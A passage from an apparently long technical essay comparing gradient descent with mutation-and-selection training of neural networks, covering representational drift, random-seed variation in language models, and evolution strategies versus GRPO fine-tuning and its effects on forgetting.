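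The choice of optimizer may matter too. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that Adam and similar methods partly undo the architecture's bias, because their steps affect the function more evenly than SGD's do. That could explain why networks trained with these methods sometimes do worse on new data. Minibatch noise can also simplify a network by switching off neurons, so a simple final network is not by itself evidence that the architecture was responsible.

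### Random draws with uneven odds

If training selected solutions in proportion to their volume, the outcome would be both random and biased. In the two-weight network with one "yes" at 1 and one "no" at 10, a single draw from the posterior would be unpredictable, but about 47 draws in 100 would switch from "yes" to "no" between 1 and 2. Each seed would give a new draw from the same distribution. Evolution combines chance and bias in the same way when mutations produce some phenotypes much more often than others.

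People set the odds when they choose a distribution of weights, because volume is defined only relative to such a distribution. In the two-weight network, making b typically ten times smaller than w raises the share of random settings that give the same output for all ten inputs from 78% to 97%. An optimizer can shift the odds further without making the outcome more predictable. In example A, replacing gradient steps with sign steps raises the average output for the new inputs from 4 to 5, while the standard deviation across seeds goes from about 1.3 to 1.4.

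A strong enough bias makes chance unimportant in practice, since a function with 99.9% of the volume would appear in almost every run. The bias in Mingard and colleagues' experiment was strong, but not that strong. Out of 10³⁰ possible functions, a few dozen accounted for 90% of the runs, and the seed influenced which of them a run produced.

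## What gradient training leaves to chance

Gradient training can leave an outcome to chance in two ways. The weights can keep moving at random within a single run after the loss has stopped falling, and runs with different seeds can reach different solutions. In genetic drift the two are linked, because random changes within each population drive populations apart, but in gradient training they are largely separate. Most of the work on movement within a run comes from neuroscientists, who noticed something similar in the brain. The best evidence on differences between seeds comes from language models.

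### A hidden layer that keeps rotating

In several parts of the brain, individual neurons change how they respond to the same smell or place over days, even though the animal's behaviour stays the same. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, studied whether SGD alone could produce it.

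Their network is a linear autoencoder. It multiplies its input x by a matrix U to get a hidden layer, multiplies the hidden layer by a second matrix W, and should return the original input. The task is the same as in the many-input version of example B, but with weight decay and without label noise. The loss on one example is

½·‖x − W·U·x‖² + (γ/2)·(‖W‖² + ‖U‖²),

where γ is the strength of the decay and ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights in W. Without decay, any invertible change to the hidden layer is free if W reverses it. Decay penalizes stretching, so only rotations and reflections remain free. A rotation changes what each hidden neuron responds to, but it leaves the output and the total size of the weights unchanged.

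The hidden layer keeps rotating because decay prevents the network from copying its input exactly. If the inputs have a variance of 1 in every direction, the network returns only 1 − γ times its input. At that point the average push from the data balances the pull of decay, but a single example upsets the balance. With one input and one hidden neuron, both weights settle at w = √(1 − γ), and the slope of the loss for an input x is

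γ·w·(1 − x²).

The slope averages to zero because x² averages 1. For an input of 0 the slope is γ·w, so the step shrinks the weight, while for an input of 2 it is −3γ·w, so the step enlarges the weight. If γ is zero, the network copies every input perfectly, so every slope is zero and the weights stop moving.

With many inputs, the pushes are at right angles to the minimum-loss manifold, as in example B, so at first they only move the weights slightly off it. Once the weights are off the manifold, the next example's gradient has a small component along it, which rotates the hidden layer a little. The gradient later pulls the weights back to the manifold, but nothing reverses the rotation. The direction of each rotation depends on which examples were drawn, so the rotations add up to a random walk.

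The walk is extremely slow. The squared distance from the manifold is typically proportional to η·γ², and the squared rotation per step is proportional to that distance times another η²·γ². For n inputs from a normal distribution, the rate works out as

D = η³·γ⁴·(n − 1)·(n + 2) / (16·(1 − γ)),

and the squared angle grows by 2D per step on average. With 10 inputs, a step size of 0.005 and γ = 0.04, which are among the settings that Pashakhanloo and Koulakov simulated, a rotation of one radian (57 degrees) would take about 220 billion steps. They could measure such slow movement because they started more than 10,000 copies of the network from the same point and averaged the results, which matched the theory closely. Halving γ makes the rotation about 16 times slower, and halving the step size makes it 8 times slower.

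How fast a representation moves also depends on the data. If a single input makes up half of the training examples, its representation moves about 46% as fast as the others, according to a formula for networks with many inputs. Experiments on the part of the brain that processes smells found a similar difference between familiar and unfamiliar smells.

Even this random walk does not explore every equally good solution. If the network has 10 inputs and 20 hidden neurons, the hidden representations fill only 10 of the 20 available dimensions, and SGD rotates them within those 10. Noise added directly to all the weights would let them move into the rest. (Evolution strategies, which perturb the weights themselves, can produce random walks of that broader kind.)

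### When the movement has a direction

Nothing favours one direction of rotation in the autoencoder, because all its solutions are rotations or reflections of one another and have the same sharpness and amount of gradient noise. In most networks, solutions along the manifold differ in sharpness and gradient noise, so noise can also produce systematic motion.

Ratzon and colleagues, in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, found both kinds of movement in one model. They simulated an animal running along a corridor and trained a network to predict what the animal would see next. Hidden neurons came to respond to particular positions, like the "place cells" of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation. The researchers then kept training, with noise added to the updates, long after performance had levelled off. During this much longer period, many neurons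 became inactive, and those still active carried more information about position.

Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak divide learning into three phases: fast improvement, slow movement in a consistent direction, and an undirected random walk. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's network was already in the third phase. A study that measures only how much neurons have changed could easily mistake the second phase for the third. The number of active neurons distinguishes the two, since it falls steadily in the second phase and stays about the same in the third.

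To test how general the pattern was, Ratzon and colleagues ran 1,117 simulations with different tasks, learning rules and kinds of noise. A referee objected that a sizeable share of these networks still had more than 60% of their neurons active at the end. The researchers replied that those networks had failed to converge, were changing very slowly, or had trained with label noise, which has less effect on the number of active neurons. That weaker effect fits the earlier finding that label noise lowers the sum of the curvatures, which a network can do without switching neurons off.

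The paper also includes recordings from four laboratories, added at the referees' request. In all of them, as animals became familiar with an environment, fewer neurons were active and each active neuron carried more information. This agrees with the model, but other processes in the brain could produce the same trend, and one referee called the analysis of the recordings brief. The evidence for directed movement in artificial networks is much stronger.

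In the identity task, a random walk may explore little of the freedom that training leaves. When all outputs have equal label noise, the entropic term does not constrain the first layer's rotation. Arditi and colleagues found that networks whose learned corrections started small ended with a first layer that rotated its input by less than a quarter turn in any plane, while larger starting corrections led to a wider range of rotations. The final rotation therefore depended largely on the starting weights. If the hidden layer had drifted quickly, 2 million training steps would have erased their effect.

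Weight decay removes most of this freedom in the identity task but leaves the rotation free in the autoencoder. In the identity task, decay shrinks only the learned corrections, and a layer that rotates its input needs a larger correction than one that leaves it unchanged. With decay, most runs from small starting weights therefore ended close to zero correction. Some runs with larger starting weights could not reach that point without crossing a region of higher loss. For those runs, decay favours a solution that reverses one direction in the first layer and reverses it back in the second.

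### Networks that differ only in the order of their neurons

Two runs with different seeds nearly always end with very different weights, but much of this difference can come from the order of the neurons. Suppose a network adds the outputs of two ReLU neurons with incoming weights of 1 and −1, so that it returns the absolute value of its input. A second run might learn the same two neurons in the opposite order, with incoming weights of −1 and 1. The two networks compute the same function, but averaging their weights makes both incoming weights 0, which gives a network that always returns zero.

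A layer of 100 neurons has about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders, all equivalent as long as the weights into and out of each neuron move together. A linear layer allows even more freedom, since any rotation of it is equivalent too. To compare two networks fairly, researchers can use permutation alignment, which reorders the neurons of one network to match those of the other as closely as possible. They can then test for linear mode connectivity by moving in a straight line from one set of weights, A, to the other, B,

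weights = (1 − t)·A + t·B,

and checking whether the loss rises as t goes from 0 to 1. In *Git Re-Basin* (2022), Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues reported pairs of independently trained image classifiers that had no such rise after alignment. The result depended on the width of the networks, and they also constructed a counterexample to the idea that all solutions are the same apart from the order of their neurons.

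The same test can show when during training chance has its effect. Jonathan Frankle and colleagues (2020) copied partly trained image classifiers and continued training the copies on differently ordered data. When they made the copies after an early stage of training, the loss did not rise between the final networks. The starting weights and the first part of training therefore seem to determine which region of the loss surface a run reaches, and later minibatch noise moves it within that region.

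However, the loss along a straight line between two networks does not establish whether they behave alike. In example A, every point on the line from (5, 0) to (−1, 3) is a perfect solution, but the networks at the two ends give very different outputs for new inputs. In example B, the networks at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) compute the same function, but the loss rises between them because the line passes through (0, 0), where the network always returns zero. Someone who wants to know whether the seed affected behaviour has to test the networks on inputs where their answers could differ.

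### Equal test scores and unequal behaviour

Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen ran such a test in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020). They fine-tuned BERT, an early transformer language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The 100 networks were almost equally accurate on the ordinary test set. The researchers then tested them on sentences where relying on shared words is misleading. For example, "the judge thanked the witness" does not imply "the witness thanked the judge", though both use the same words. On some types of sentence, accuracy varied greatly from run to run.

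All 100 runs began with the same pretrained network, so the differences arose during fine-tuning. In their work on underspecification, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues (2020) also found that networks behaved differently when only their random seeds differed.

Jeevesh Juneja and colleagues later connected this to the shape of the loss surface in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2023). Their fine-tuned text classifiers formed clusters. The loss stayed low along a straight line between two networks in the same cluster but rose between networks in different clusters. Different clusters also relied on different shortcuts, so linear connectivity reflected a difference in behaviour here, although it does not have to.

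### Fifty language models

Fine-tuning uses relatively little data, so seeds might matter less when a language model trains from scratch on far more text. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing 10 seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each run lasted 143,000 steps, and the seed determined both the starting weights and how the text was divided into batches.

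Models of the same size trained from different seeds had similar average accuracy on multiple-choice tests, except in two of the 50 runs. Both exceptions were 410-million-weight models whose loss had suddenly spiked during training. Statistics on the weights showed that these runs had started to deviate long before their test results fell, but the final results could not be predicted reliably until at least step 120,000 of 143,000. The models also represented similar amounts of grammatical and other linguistic information, and at similar points in training.

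Their individual answers agreed much less than their average scores. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For most of training, κ between seeds was about 0.5 on two tests of school science. If each question has four equally likely answers, two models with κ = 0.5 agree on 62.5% of the questions. Some of this disagreement is unsurprising, because small models often have to guess and may guess differently. But κ was higher, at about 0.7, around step 1,000, when the models still knew very little. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models were then giving the same wrong default answers.

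Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that five of the ten seeds assigned to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If two models give a token the probabilities p and q, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models is

the sum over all tokens of p·ln(p/q).

The KL divergence between two models' predictions is zero if the models agree completely. If there are two possible tokens, and one model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10% while the other gives them 60% and 40%, the KL divergence from the first model to the second is about 0.23 nats.

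The divergence fell, rose and fell again as the models improved. Until about step 16, all the models gave nearly equal probabilities to every token. By step 256 they had learned how common each token is and had become very similar. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they began to use the context and quickly diverged. After that they slowly became more alike again, the larger models faster than the smaller ones. The smallest models ended with about as much divergence as they had at the start. The loss fell throughout, so the models were fitting the data better even while they diverged.

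The seed had the least influence on common tokens and on grammatical words such as "the". On rare tokens, the models disagreed more at the end of training than before it began. Nouns, verbs and adjectives also remained more variable than grammatical words. This is probably because rare words appear in fewer training examples, so the data constrain the predictions less. Fehlauer and colleagues used only 4,662 tokens of English text, but they found similar phases in a test of grammar and, for the later part of training, in a set of BERT models.

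It is unclear whether models as large as today's commercial ones would keep converging, and nobody has published a comparable set of runs at that scale. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten runs of a model with 7 billion weights, but the developers have not released the intermediate versions. Perfect models of the same text would have to agree on the text itself, but they could still differ on prompts unlike anything in it.

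### Outcomes with two peaks

Averages over seeds can hide a split between runs that learn a skill and runs that do not. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) looked for such splits with far more seeds than usual.

Their clearest case is an experiment in which they trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" Two rules fit all the training examples. The network could move the main clause's auxiliary verb, which is correct in English, or whichever auxiliary verb comes first. The rules give different results for "My unicorn that does swim can fly", where the correct question begins with "Can" but the other rule puts "Does" first. On test sentences of this kind, a network that has learned the English rule scores 100%, and one that has learned the other scores 0%.

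Each setting had 80 seeds. The settings also differed in how many of the other training sentences had a nested structure that hints at the English rule. When 10% were nested, some seeds scored 0% and others between 80% and 100%. More nested sentences made the English rule more likely, but even when all of them were nested, a few runs still learned the wrong rule. When 90% were nested, three-layer networks mostly scored around 70%, because they applied neither rule consistently, while most six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored 0%. The larger networks were more consistent, but chance still affected which rule each of them followed.

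Zhao and colleagues found similar splits in arithmetic. They trained networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each network size. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trained one network of each size might therefore conclude that the skill appears suddenly at a certain size, when only the probability of learning it has increased.

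In a third experiment, a language model with half a billion weights had its last attention layer and its output layer randomized, and was then trained further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, some of the 80 runs scored almost zero because they never learned to answer in the required format. The others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. When the questions made up more than 20%, all the runs learned the format. A model three times as large learned the format in every run with only 10%.

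A pass mark can split a continuum into two groups, so Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss on the test questions. Its distribution still had two peaks for both the grammar task and the multiple-choice questions, while that of the training loss had only one. The split was therefore not just an effect of scoring. But these networks were either small or only partly randomized, so the experiments cannot show how often large models split like this when they train from scratch.

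Some apparent splits may also be differences in timing. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) went back to the Pythia models and looked for the training step at which each seed acquired a particular skill. One task was to continue a repeated sequence by predicting 9 after the numbers 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8. Models of the same size trained from different seeds learned this at very different times, and some of the smaller models never did. At each of the two largest sizes, all ten seeds succeeded, and larger models learned earlier on average. If training had stopped earlier, more of the seeds would have counted as failures.

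When a model did learn the skill, the probability it gave to the right answer jumped within about 1,000 steps. Over the same steps, several of its attention heads (the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens each prediction draws on) changed from spreading their attention evenly to focusing on the relevant tokens. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns of 16 heads into the version of the model saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the skill. This is good evidence that the model had lacked the skill mainly because it hadn't yet learned these patterns.

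### Whether the same circuits recur

Networks trained from different random seeds could also perform the same learned skill in different ways. If chance determined which of many possible circuits (parts of a network that perform a particular task) formed, different runs should contain different circuits.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes four language models trained identically except for their random seeds. The researchers measured how strongly the prediction of each token responded to small changes in different parts of the network, and drew maps that placed tokens with similar responses close together. The large-scale features of the maps were very similar in all four models. The maps also differed in some ways, but the researchers had examined only one model in detail and did not know what caused the differences.

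Finding different circuits in two models is weak evidence that the models work differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou and Niu, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the task of copying a sequence, using tokens that ranged from common to rare. The circuits had different connections but were largely interchangeable. In all models except the smallest, a core that most of the circuits shared achieved at least 99% of a circuit's performance. Repeating the extraction on the same model with equally common tokens also produced different circuits, so the method evidently picks one of several descriptions of the same computation. Anyone who compares circuits between seeds should first check how much they vary within a single model, and then test whether one circuit can replace the other.

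### Which marks of random choice are present

A neutral allele spreads regardless of its effects, ends differently in replicate populations, and eventually becomes fixed or disappears. The autoencoder's rotating hidden layer shares the first two properties. The rotations average to zero whatever the neurons respond to, and copies that start from the same point move apart. But the layer never becomes fixed, because it can always rotate back. The slow loss of active neurons that Ratzon and colleagues describe is different because it leads towards a particular kind of solution and continues in the same direction from run to run.

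Chance only partly determines which of the two rules of grammar a model learns. The random numbers that set the starting weights have nothing to do with grammar, but training turns them into unequal odds that depend on the rules themselves. This resembles evolution with a strong mutation bias more than drift between two neutral alleles with equal odds. The bias also limits how often replicates differ. If nine runs in ten learn the English rule, two runs chosen at random will follow different rules only 18% of the time.

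Models of the same size trained from different random seeds have quite different weights but nearly the same average loss. They agree closely on common words but much less on rare words, individual test questions and sentences for which the training data support more than one answer. A developer who trains only one model can't see this variation, and a standard test score may not reveal it.

The third mark is the hardest to find. Baherwani and colleagues report that once a Pythia model acquired one of the skills they tested, it kept that skill for the rest of training. This resembles fixation but probably has a different cause. The skill lowers the loss, so the gradient restores it if noise weakens it, much as selection protects a beneficial allele. When two rules fit the data equally well, the choice between them is protected only because a network that consistently follows one gets no push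 towards the other. That choice can last as long as the training data stay the same. It is less final than the loss of an allele, because new examples on which the rules disagree would produce a gradient, which could replace one rule with the other during further training.

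## Networks trained by mutation and selection compared with networks trained by gradients

Evolution usually works on organisms and gradient descent on neural networks, so it can be hard to tell whether a difference in their results comes from the method or from the system it is applied to. Researchers can avoid this by training the same network once by following the slope of the loss and once by changing the weights at random and favouring the changes that score well. Several mathematical results describe the two methods as nearly equivalent in their average step, which is zero where the loss is flat.

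### Small mutations and the slope of the loss

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed one of the simplest forms of training by mutation. There is a single network and no population. At each step, the algorithm adds an independent random number with mean zero and variance σ² to every weight. It keeps the mutation if the loss does not rise. If the loss rises by ΔL, it keeps the mutation with probability e^(−β·ΔL), where a larger β makes the rule stricter, and otherwise it restores the old weights. For very small mutations, the weights then follow

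change per step = −(βσ²/2) × gradient + white noise of variance σ².

White noise here is equally strong in every direction and independent across weights. The other term is ordinary gradient descent with step size βσ²/2, although the algorithm never computes a gradient.

A single weight shows where this term comes from. Suppose the loss rises with slope g as the weight increases. If the algorithm kept every mutation, increases and decreases in the weight would cancel on average. But it keeps every downhill mutation and rejects an uphill mutation of size ε with probability about βgε. Half of all mutations are uphill, so rejecting some of them shifts the average change by −βgσ²/2. If g is zero, the algorithm rejects no mutations and only the noise remains.

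The researchers tested the theory on networks trained to reproduce a sine curve. For a network with 90 weights, the average of 1,000 mutation runs closely followed a gradient descent run, as did the average of 100 runs for a deeper network with 7,489 weights. Both tests used the strictest rule, which rejects any mutation that increases the loss. With a looser rule (β = 1,000), single runs looked little like gradient descent, but the average over many runs matched it.

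Whitelam and colleagues infer that the two methods produce the same networks, which will therefore do equally well on new data, but this doesn't follow for individual runs. In example B, gradient descent that starts at exactly (0, 0) never moves, because the gradient there is zero. Mutation runs from the same point reach the two branches equally often, so their average also stays at (0, 0). This average matches gradient descent exactly, even though every mutation run learns the task and gradient descent does not.

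The acceptance rule also affects how far the weights can move along a flat floor. In example A, when the weights are very close to the line of solutions, almost any mutation takes them farther from it. The strictest rule rejects the whole mutation, including its movement along the line, so the random walk nearly stops, while a looser rule lets it continue.

### An idealized form of natural selection

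A similar proof shows that, in a simplified model of natural selection, the average successful mutation points in the direction in which fitness rises fastest. In this model, each genome is a list of numbers with a fixed fitness. A parent leaves one exact copy and one slightly mutated copy, mutations are equally likely in every direction, and the fitter copy is more likely to become the next parent.

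In this model, mutation and selection follow the gradient on average because of symmetry. For every mutation that veers to one side of the steepest direction, an equally likely and equally fit mutation veers to the other side, so their sideways effects cancel. Only the gradient distinguishes one direction from another. Almost any method that makes small, unbiased trials and prefers the better ones will therefore follow the gradient on average, so this is a weak form of similarity between mutation and selection and gradient descent.

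The proof extends to larger populations whose members exchange genes, if each mutation is too small to change the effects of the others. Real natural selection doesn't fully meet any of the proof's conditions. DNA consists of separate letters, some mutations are more common than others, and an organism's fitness depends on its surroundings and on other organisms. A mutation bias, for instance, would shift the average step away from the gradient.

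### Why mutation noise is unlike minibatch noise

Even where the average steps of the two methods agree, the noise can differ. Suppose half of the training examples give the loss a slope of +1 for each of two weights, and the other half give it a slope of −1 for both, so the average slope is zero for each weight. With a step size of 0.01 and one example at a time, each SGD step either raises both weights by 0.01 or lowers both by the same amount. After 10,000 steps, each weight has typically moved by about 1, but the difference between them has not changed.

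Mutations of the same typical size move the two weights independently, so after 10,000 steps the difference between them has typically changed by about 1.4. Selection cannot make the weights move together, because the loss has no average slope for it to act on. Mutation therefore moves the weights around a plane, while SGD moves them back and forth along a line in that plane.

One defence of the comparison is that natural selection also works from samples. If two alleles both help in wet years and do harm in dry ones, their frequencies will rise and fall together, much as the two weights do under SGD. Neighbouring genes also tend to spread together. A more realistic model of selection would therefore have correlated noise too.

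This is a fair reply, but it does not establish the equivalence, because the proof assumes that each genome has a fixed fitness. It also doesn't account for strict neutrality. Two alleles that are equally fit in both wet and dry years still undergo genetic drift, whereas SGD does not move a weight whose gradient is zero on every example.

### Population size as a source of noise

Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, study algorithms that try several random changes to a network and keep the best one. They prove that as the number of trials grows, the chosen change converges on average to the SGD step for the same minibatch. The theorem assumes small steps, a smooth loss and a nonzero gradient. With fewer trials, the chosen change differs more from the gradient, so a small population adds noise. Kucharavy and colleagues connect this noise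 with genetic drift, which is also stronger in small populations.

Finding a random direction close to the gradient would take an impractical number of trials. In 100 dimensions, a random direction has only about a 1 in 10³¹ chance of lying within 30 degrees of the gradient. Yet a network with 9,854 weights learned to recognize handwritten digits with only 20 trials per step, and its accuracy passed 60% after 800 steps.

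Training can succeed because a change can lower the loss without resembling the gradient. If the loss is nearly linear over such a small distance, the best of 20 random directions in 9,854 dimensions is typically about 89 degrees from the direction of steepest descent. Over 99.9% of its squared length is then perpendicular to steepest descent and does not help lower the loss. Kucharavy and colleagues found that the directions of successful changes were statistically indistinguishable from random ones.

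The small part of each mutation step that lowers the loss adds up over many steps, because it points in a consistent direction wherever the loss slopes. Along flat directions, the steps add up to a random walk. Gradient descent moves along those directions only through its own noise and weight decay. The two methods should therefore reach similar losses with weights that are far apart, and the distance should be greater in larger networks.

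### One language model, two methods

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) tested this in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* with Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion weights. They trained it further on four kinds of questions, with 200 of each: Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target), mathematics, chemistry, and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text).

One of their methods was evolution strategies (ES), which tries many random changes and combines them. At each step, it makes 30 copies of the model and adds different random numbers to all the weights of each copy. It scores every copy by how many questions it answers correctly, then rescales the scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The update is

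new weights = old weights + α × average of (rescaled score × perturbation).

The algorithm moves the weights toward the perturbations that scored above average and away from those that scored below average, then discards the 30 copies.

The other method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. The model writes eight answers to each question, and the gradient step makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Training on one kind of question at a time gave these accuracies in percent on new questions:

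| Task | Before training | GRPO | ES, 100 steps | ES, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Mathematics | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| BoolQ | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

With 100 steps, ES was slightly more accurate than GRPO on three tasks and clearly less accurate on chemistry. It also used about 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO, and about 11 times as much with 300 steps, so the table does not show that ES is more efficient. The accuracies are similar enough to compare which solutions each method chooses.

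### How far ES moves the weights

The update rule makes it possible to calculate in advance how far ES will move a weight that has no effect on the scores. Each copy's perturbation of that weight is then independent of its score. The update to the weight is α/30 times a sum of 30 random numbers, each multiplied by a rescaled score. Because the squares of the rescaled scores always add up to 30, the variance of the update is α²/30. For a population of N and T steps, it is α²T/N per weight. Adding up d weights gives the expected squared distance from the start,

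α²Td/N.

Hoy and colleagues used α = 0.00075 and N = 30, and the model has d = 4.02 billion weights. After 100 steps, a typical weight should have changed by only 0.0014, but the total distance should be 0.0014 × √(4.02 billion), or about 87. They trained the model on the four tasks in turn, with 100 ES steps for each, and measured the total distance from the original weights:

| After training on | ES, predicted | ES, measured | GRPO, measured |
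|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 86.8 | 87.3 | 1.00 |
| Mathematics | 122.8 | 122.8 | 1.15 |
| Chemistry | 150.4 | 150.0 | 1.65 |
| BoolQ | 173.7 | 173.0 | 1.84 |

The prediction treats the loss as flat and has no adjustable constants, yet it is within 1% each time. Almost all the movement under ES was therefore a random walk, and the part that raised Countdown accuracy from about 20% to 75% was too small to noticeably affect the total.

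Rescaling the scores keeps the random walk going. If the 30 copies differ only by chance, the rescaled scores still have a standard deviation of 1, and the next update is as large as the ones before it. In example A, with α = 0.01 and a population of 25, ES runs that start from the same weights would typically spread by 0.2 along the line of solutions in 10,000 steps, and by 2 in a million. Their outputs for the new inputs 2 and 1 would vary across runs with a standard deviation of about 0.27 after 10,000 steps and 2.7 after a million. Gradient descent would leave all the runs at the same point on the line.

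In longer runs of 500 steps, the squared distance grew at 96% of the predicted rate in the Qwen model and at 102% in a Llama model with 3.2 billion weights. The large weight matrices followed the formula closely, but the small sets of weights that rescale signals between layers did not. In the Llama model, these moved quickly at first and typically covered 90% of their final squared distance by about step 130, whereas a random walk would have taken until step 450. The training task evidently constrains these weights, pushing them back when they move away from certain values.

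Not every flat direction gives a pure random walk under ES. ES improves the average score of the perturbed copies, so it also responds to how well a solution tolerates perturbation. In example B, if the perturbations have a standard deviation of σ, the copies of a network on the curve w1·w2 = 1 have an average loss of

σ²·(w1² + w2²) + σ⁴,

which is lowest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). ES therefore adds a systematic motion towards the balanced solution on top of its random walk. This is closer to the evolution of robust genotypes than the bias of SGD is, because in both cases the preference comes from the performance of altered copies.

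### What the two solutions share

ES and GRPO made changes that were almost at right angles to each other. Hoy and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for changes at right angles. After training on Countdown, the cosine was 0.0001. Two random directions in 4 billion dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.000016 (ignoring the sign), so the changes were more aligned than chance would predict, but still only very slightly.

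They explain the small cosine by supposing that both methods make the same useful change and that ES adds a long random walk to it. If this were the full explanation, the cosine after Countdown would be about 1/87, or 0.011, because the useful change would have a length of 1.00 and the ES change a length of 87.3. The measured cosine is roughly a hundred times smaller, so ES moved the model less than 0.01 in the direction that GRPO moved it 1.00. Either most of GRPO's change was also irrelevant to the task, or the model can learn Countdown in several ways. The experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities.

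Hoy and colleagues also looked for a barrier between the solutions by testing models a quarter, half and three quarters of the way along the straight line between them. Accuracy on each task stayed close to or above the level expected from the two ends. A line of good solutions fits the picture of a wide floor with many flat directions. But two networks joined by such a line can still behave differently on questions unlike the training data, as in example A.

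The researchers also moved the original model different distances in each direction. In the GRPO direction, accuracy on the trained task rose within a very short distance and fell quickly beyond the trained solution. In the ES direction, it rose slowly over a much longer distance. On tests unrelated to the training, moving the model in the ES direction did about as much harm as moving it the same distance in a random direction.

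### Whether the random walk is harmless

A direction that is flat for Countdown need not be flat for anything else the model can do. Two hundred arithmetic puzzles barely constrain what it knows about history, for example. Suppose the original weights are near a minimum of the loss on some other task. A random walk then raises that loss by an average of about

½ × (α²T/N) × the sum of the curvatures of that loss.

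The damage should grow in proportion to the number of steps and continue after the new task is learned. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) reported this pattern in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on Countdown and tested it on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text. ES reached nearly its best Countdown accuracy after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its peak. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. By step 500, ES had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had.

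The evidence from Hoy and colleagues is mixed. Over the four tasks, the ES model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO model's rose to 78.3%. On an instruction-following test, the ES model gained 2.2 percentage points and the GRPO model lost 1.3. The ES model also lost some of what it had just learned, with its average Countdown accuracy over three seeds falling from 74.5% to 64.9% by the end of the sequence, though the seeds differed widely. The GRPO model's Countdown accuracy rose slightly. Training for 300 ES steps per task instead of 100 caused much sharper losses on earlier tasks, as one would expect if a longer random walk does more damage.

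Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, dispute that moving a model's weights far must cause forgetting. They trained three models on a large set of school mathematics problems and a fourth on harder problems, giving ES and GRPO equal computation. ES moved the models 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO but largely preserved their results on other tests. In the three models trained on school mathematics, ES changed the average accuracy over five such tests, with one answer per question, by between −0.5 and +1.5 percentage points. GRPO did slightly better than ES in all three cases.

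The comparison reversed when each model had 32 attempts per question. On average, ES raised the chance that at least one answer was correct, and GRPO lowered it. GRPO tends to concentrate on a narrower range of answers, which improves the typical answer but makes rare correct ones rarer. Two models with similar accuracy on single answers can therefore differ in what they produce over many attempts.

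Ba and colleagues also reversed small changes to the weights to see how much of the movement the models needed. In one model, they undid all changes of up to 0.0015, which made up 92% of the changes, and accuracy on the trained task stayed broadly the same. They conclude that a small subset of the changes produces the gains. The test is not decisive, because small changes contribute little to the total distance. With only the remaining 8% of the changes, the model was still 64% as far from its starting point.

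They suggest that the forgetting reported by Abdi and colleagues was due to overfitting on a small training set of 200 examples. This is plausible, but the model trained with GRPO on the same 200 examples did not forget, so ES would have to overfit more than GRPO. Random directions also do about as much harm as the ES direction, which counts against overfitting as the only cause, since a random direction has not been fitted to anything. A direct test would be to run ES with random scores, which should produce the same random walk without teaching the model anything. If the model still forgot, the random walk would be the cause.

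The studies also differ in their models, training data and tests, any of which could affect the amount of forgetting. Ba and colleagues caution that ES may preserve abilities unevenly across tasks and repeated rounds of training. The results so far show that a long random walk can be nearly harmless, but they don't establish that this is true in general.

Developers can partly control how far the random walk goes by choosing the population size. Using four times as many copies halves the distance but takes four times as much computation per step. Ba and colleagues found that larger models learned almost as well with small populations as with large ones. Developers may therefore use fewer copies to save computation, which would lengthen the walk.

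### Where the experiments differ from both theories

Hoy and colleagues compare ES with noiseless gradient descent in their calculations, but their GRPO runs used AdamW, randomly sampled answers and a step size that fell steadily towards zero. AdamW tends to enlarge the steps of weights with small gradients, so it can move weights that plain gradient descent would barely change. Its weight decay had little effect in such short runs, since even at a strength of 0.1 it would have shrunk an unused weight by only about 0.004% during one task.

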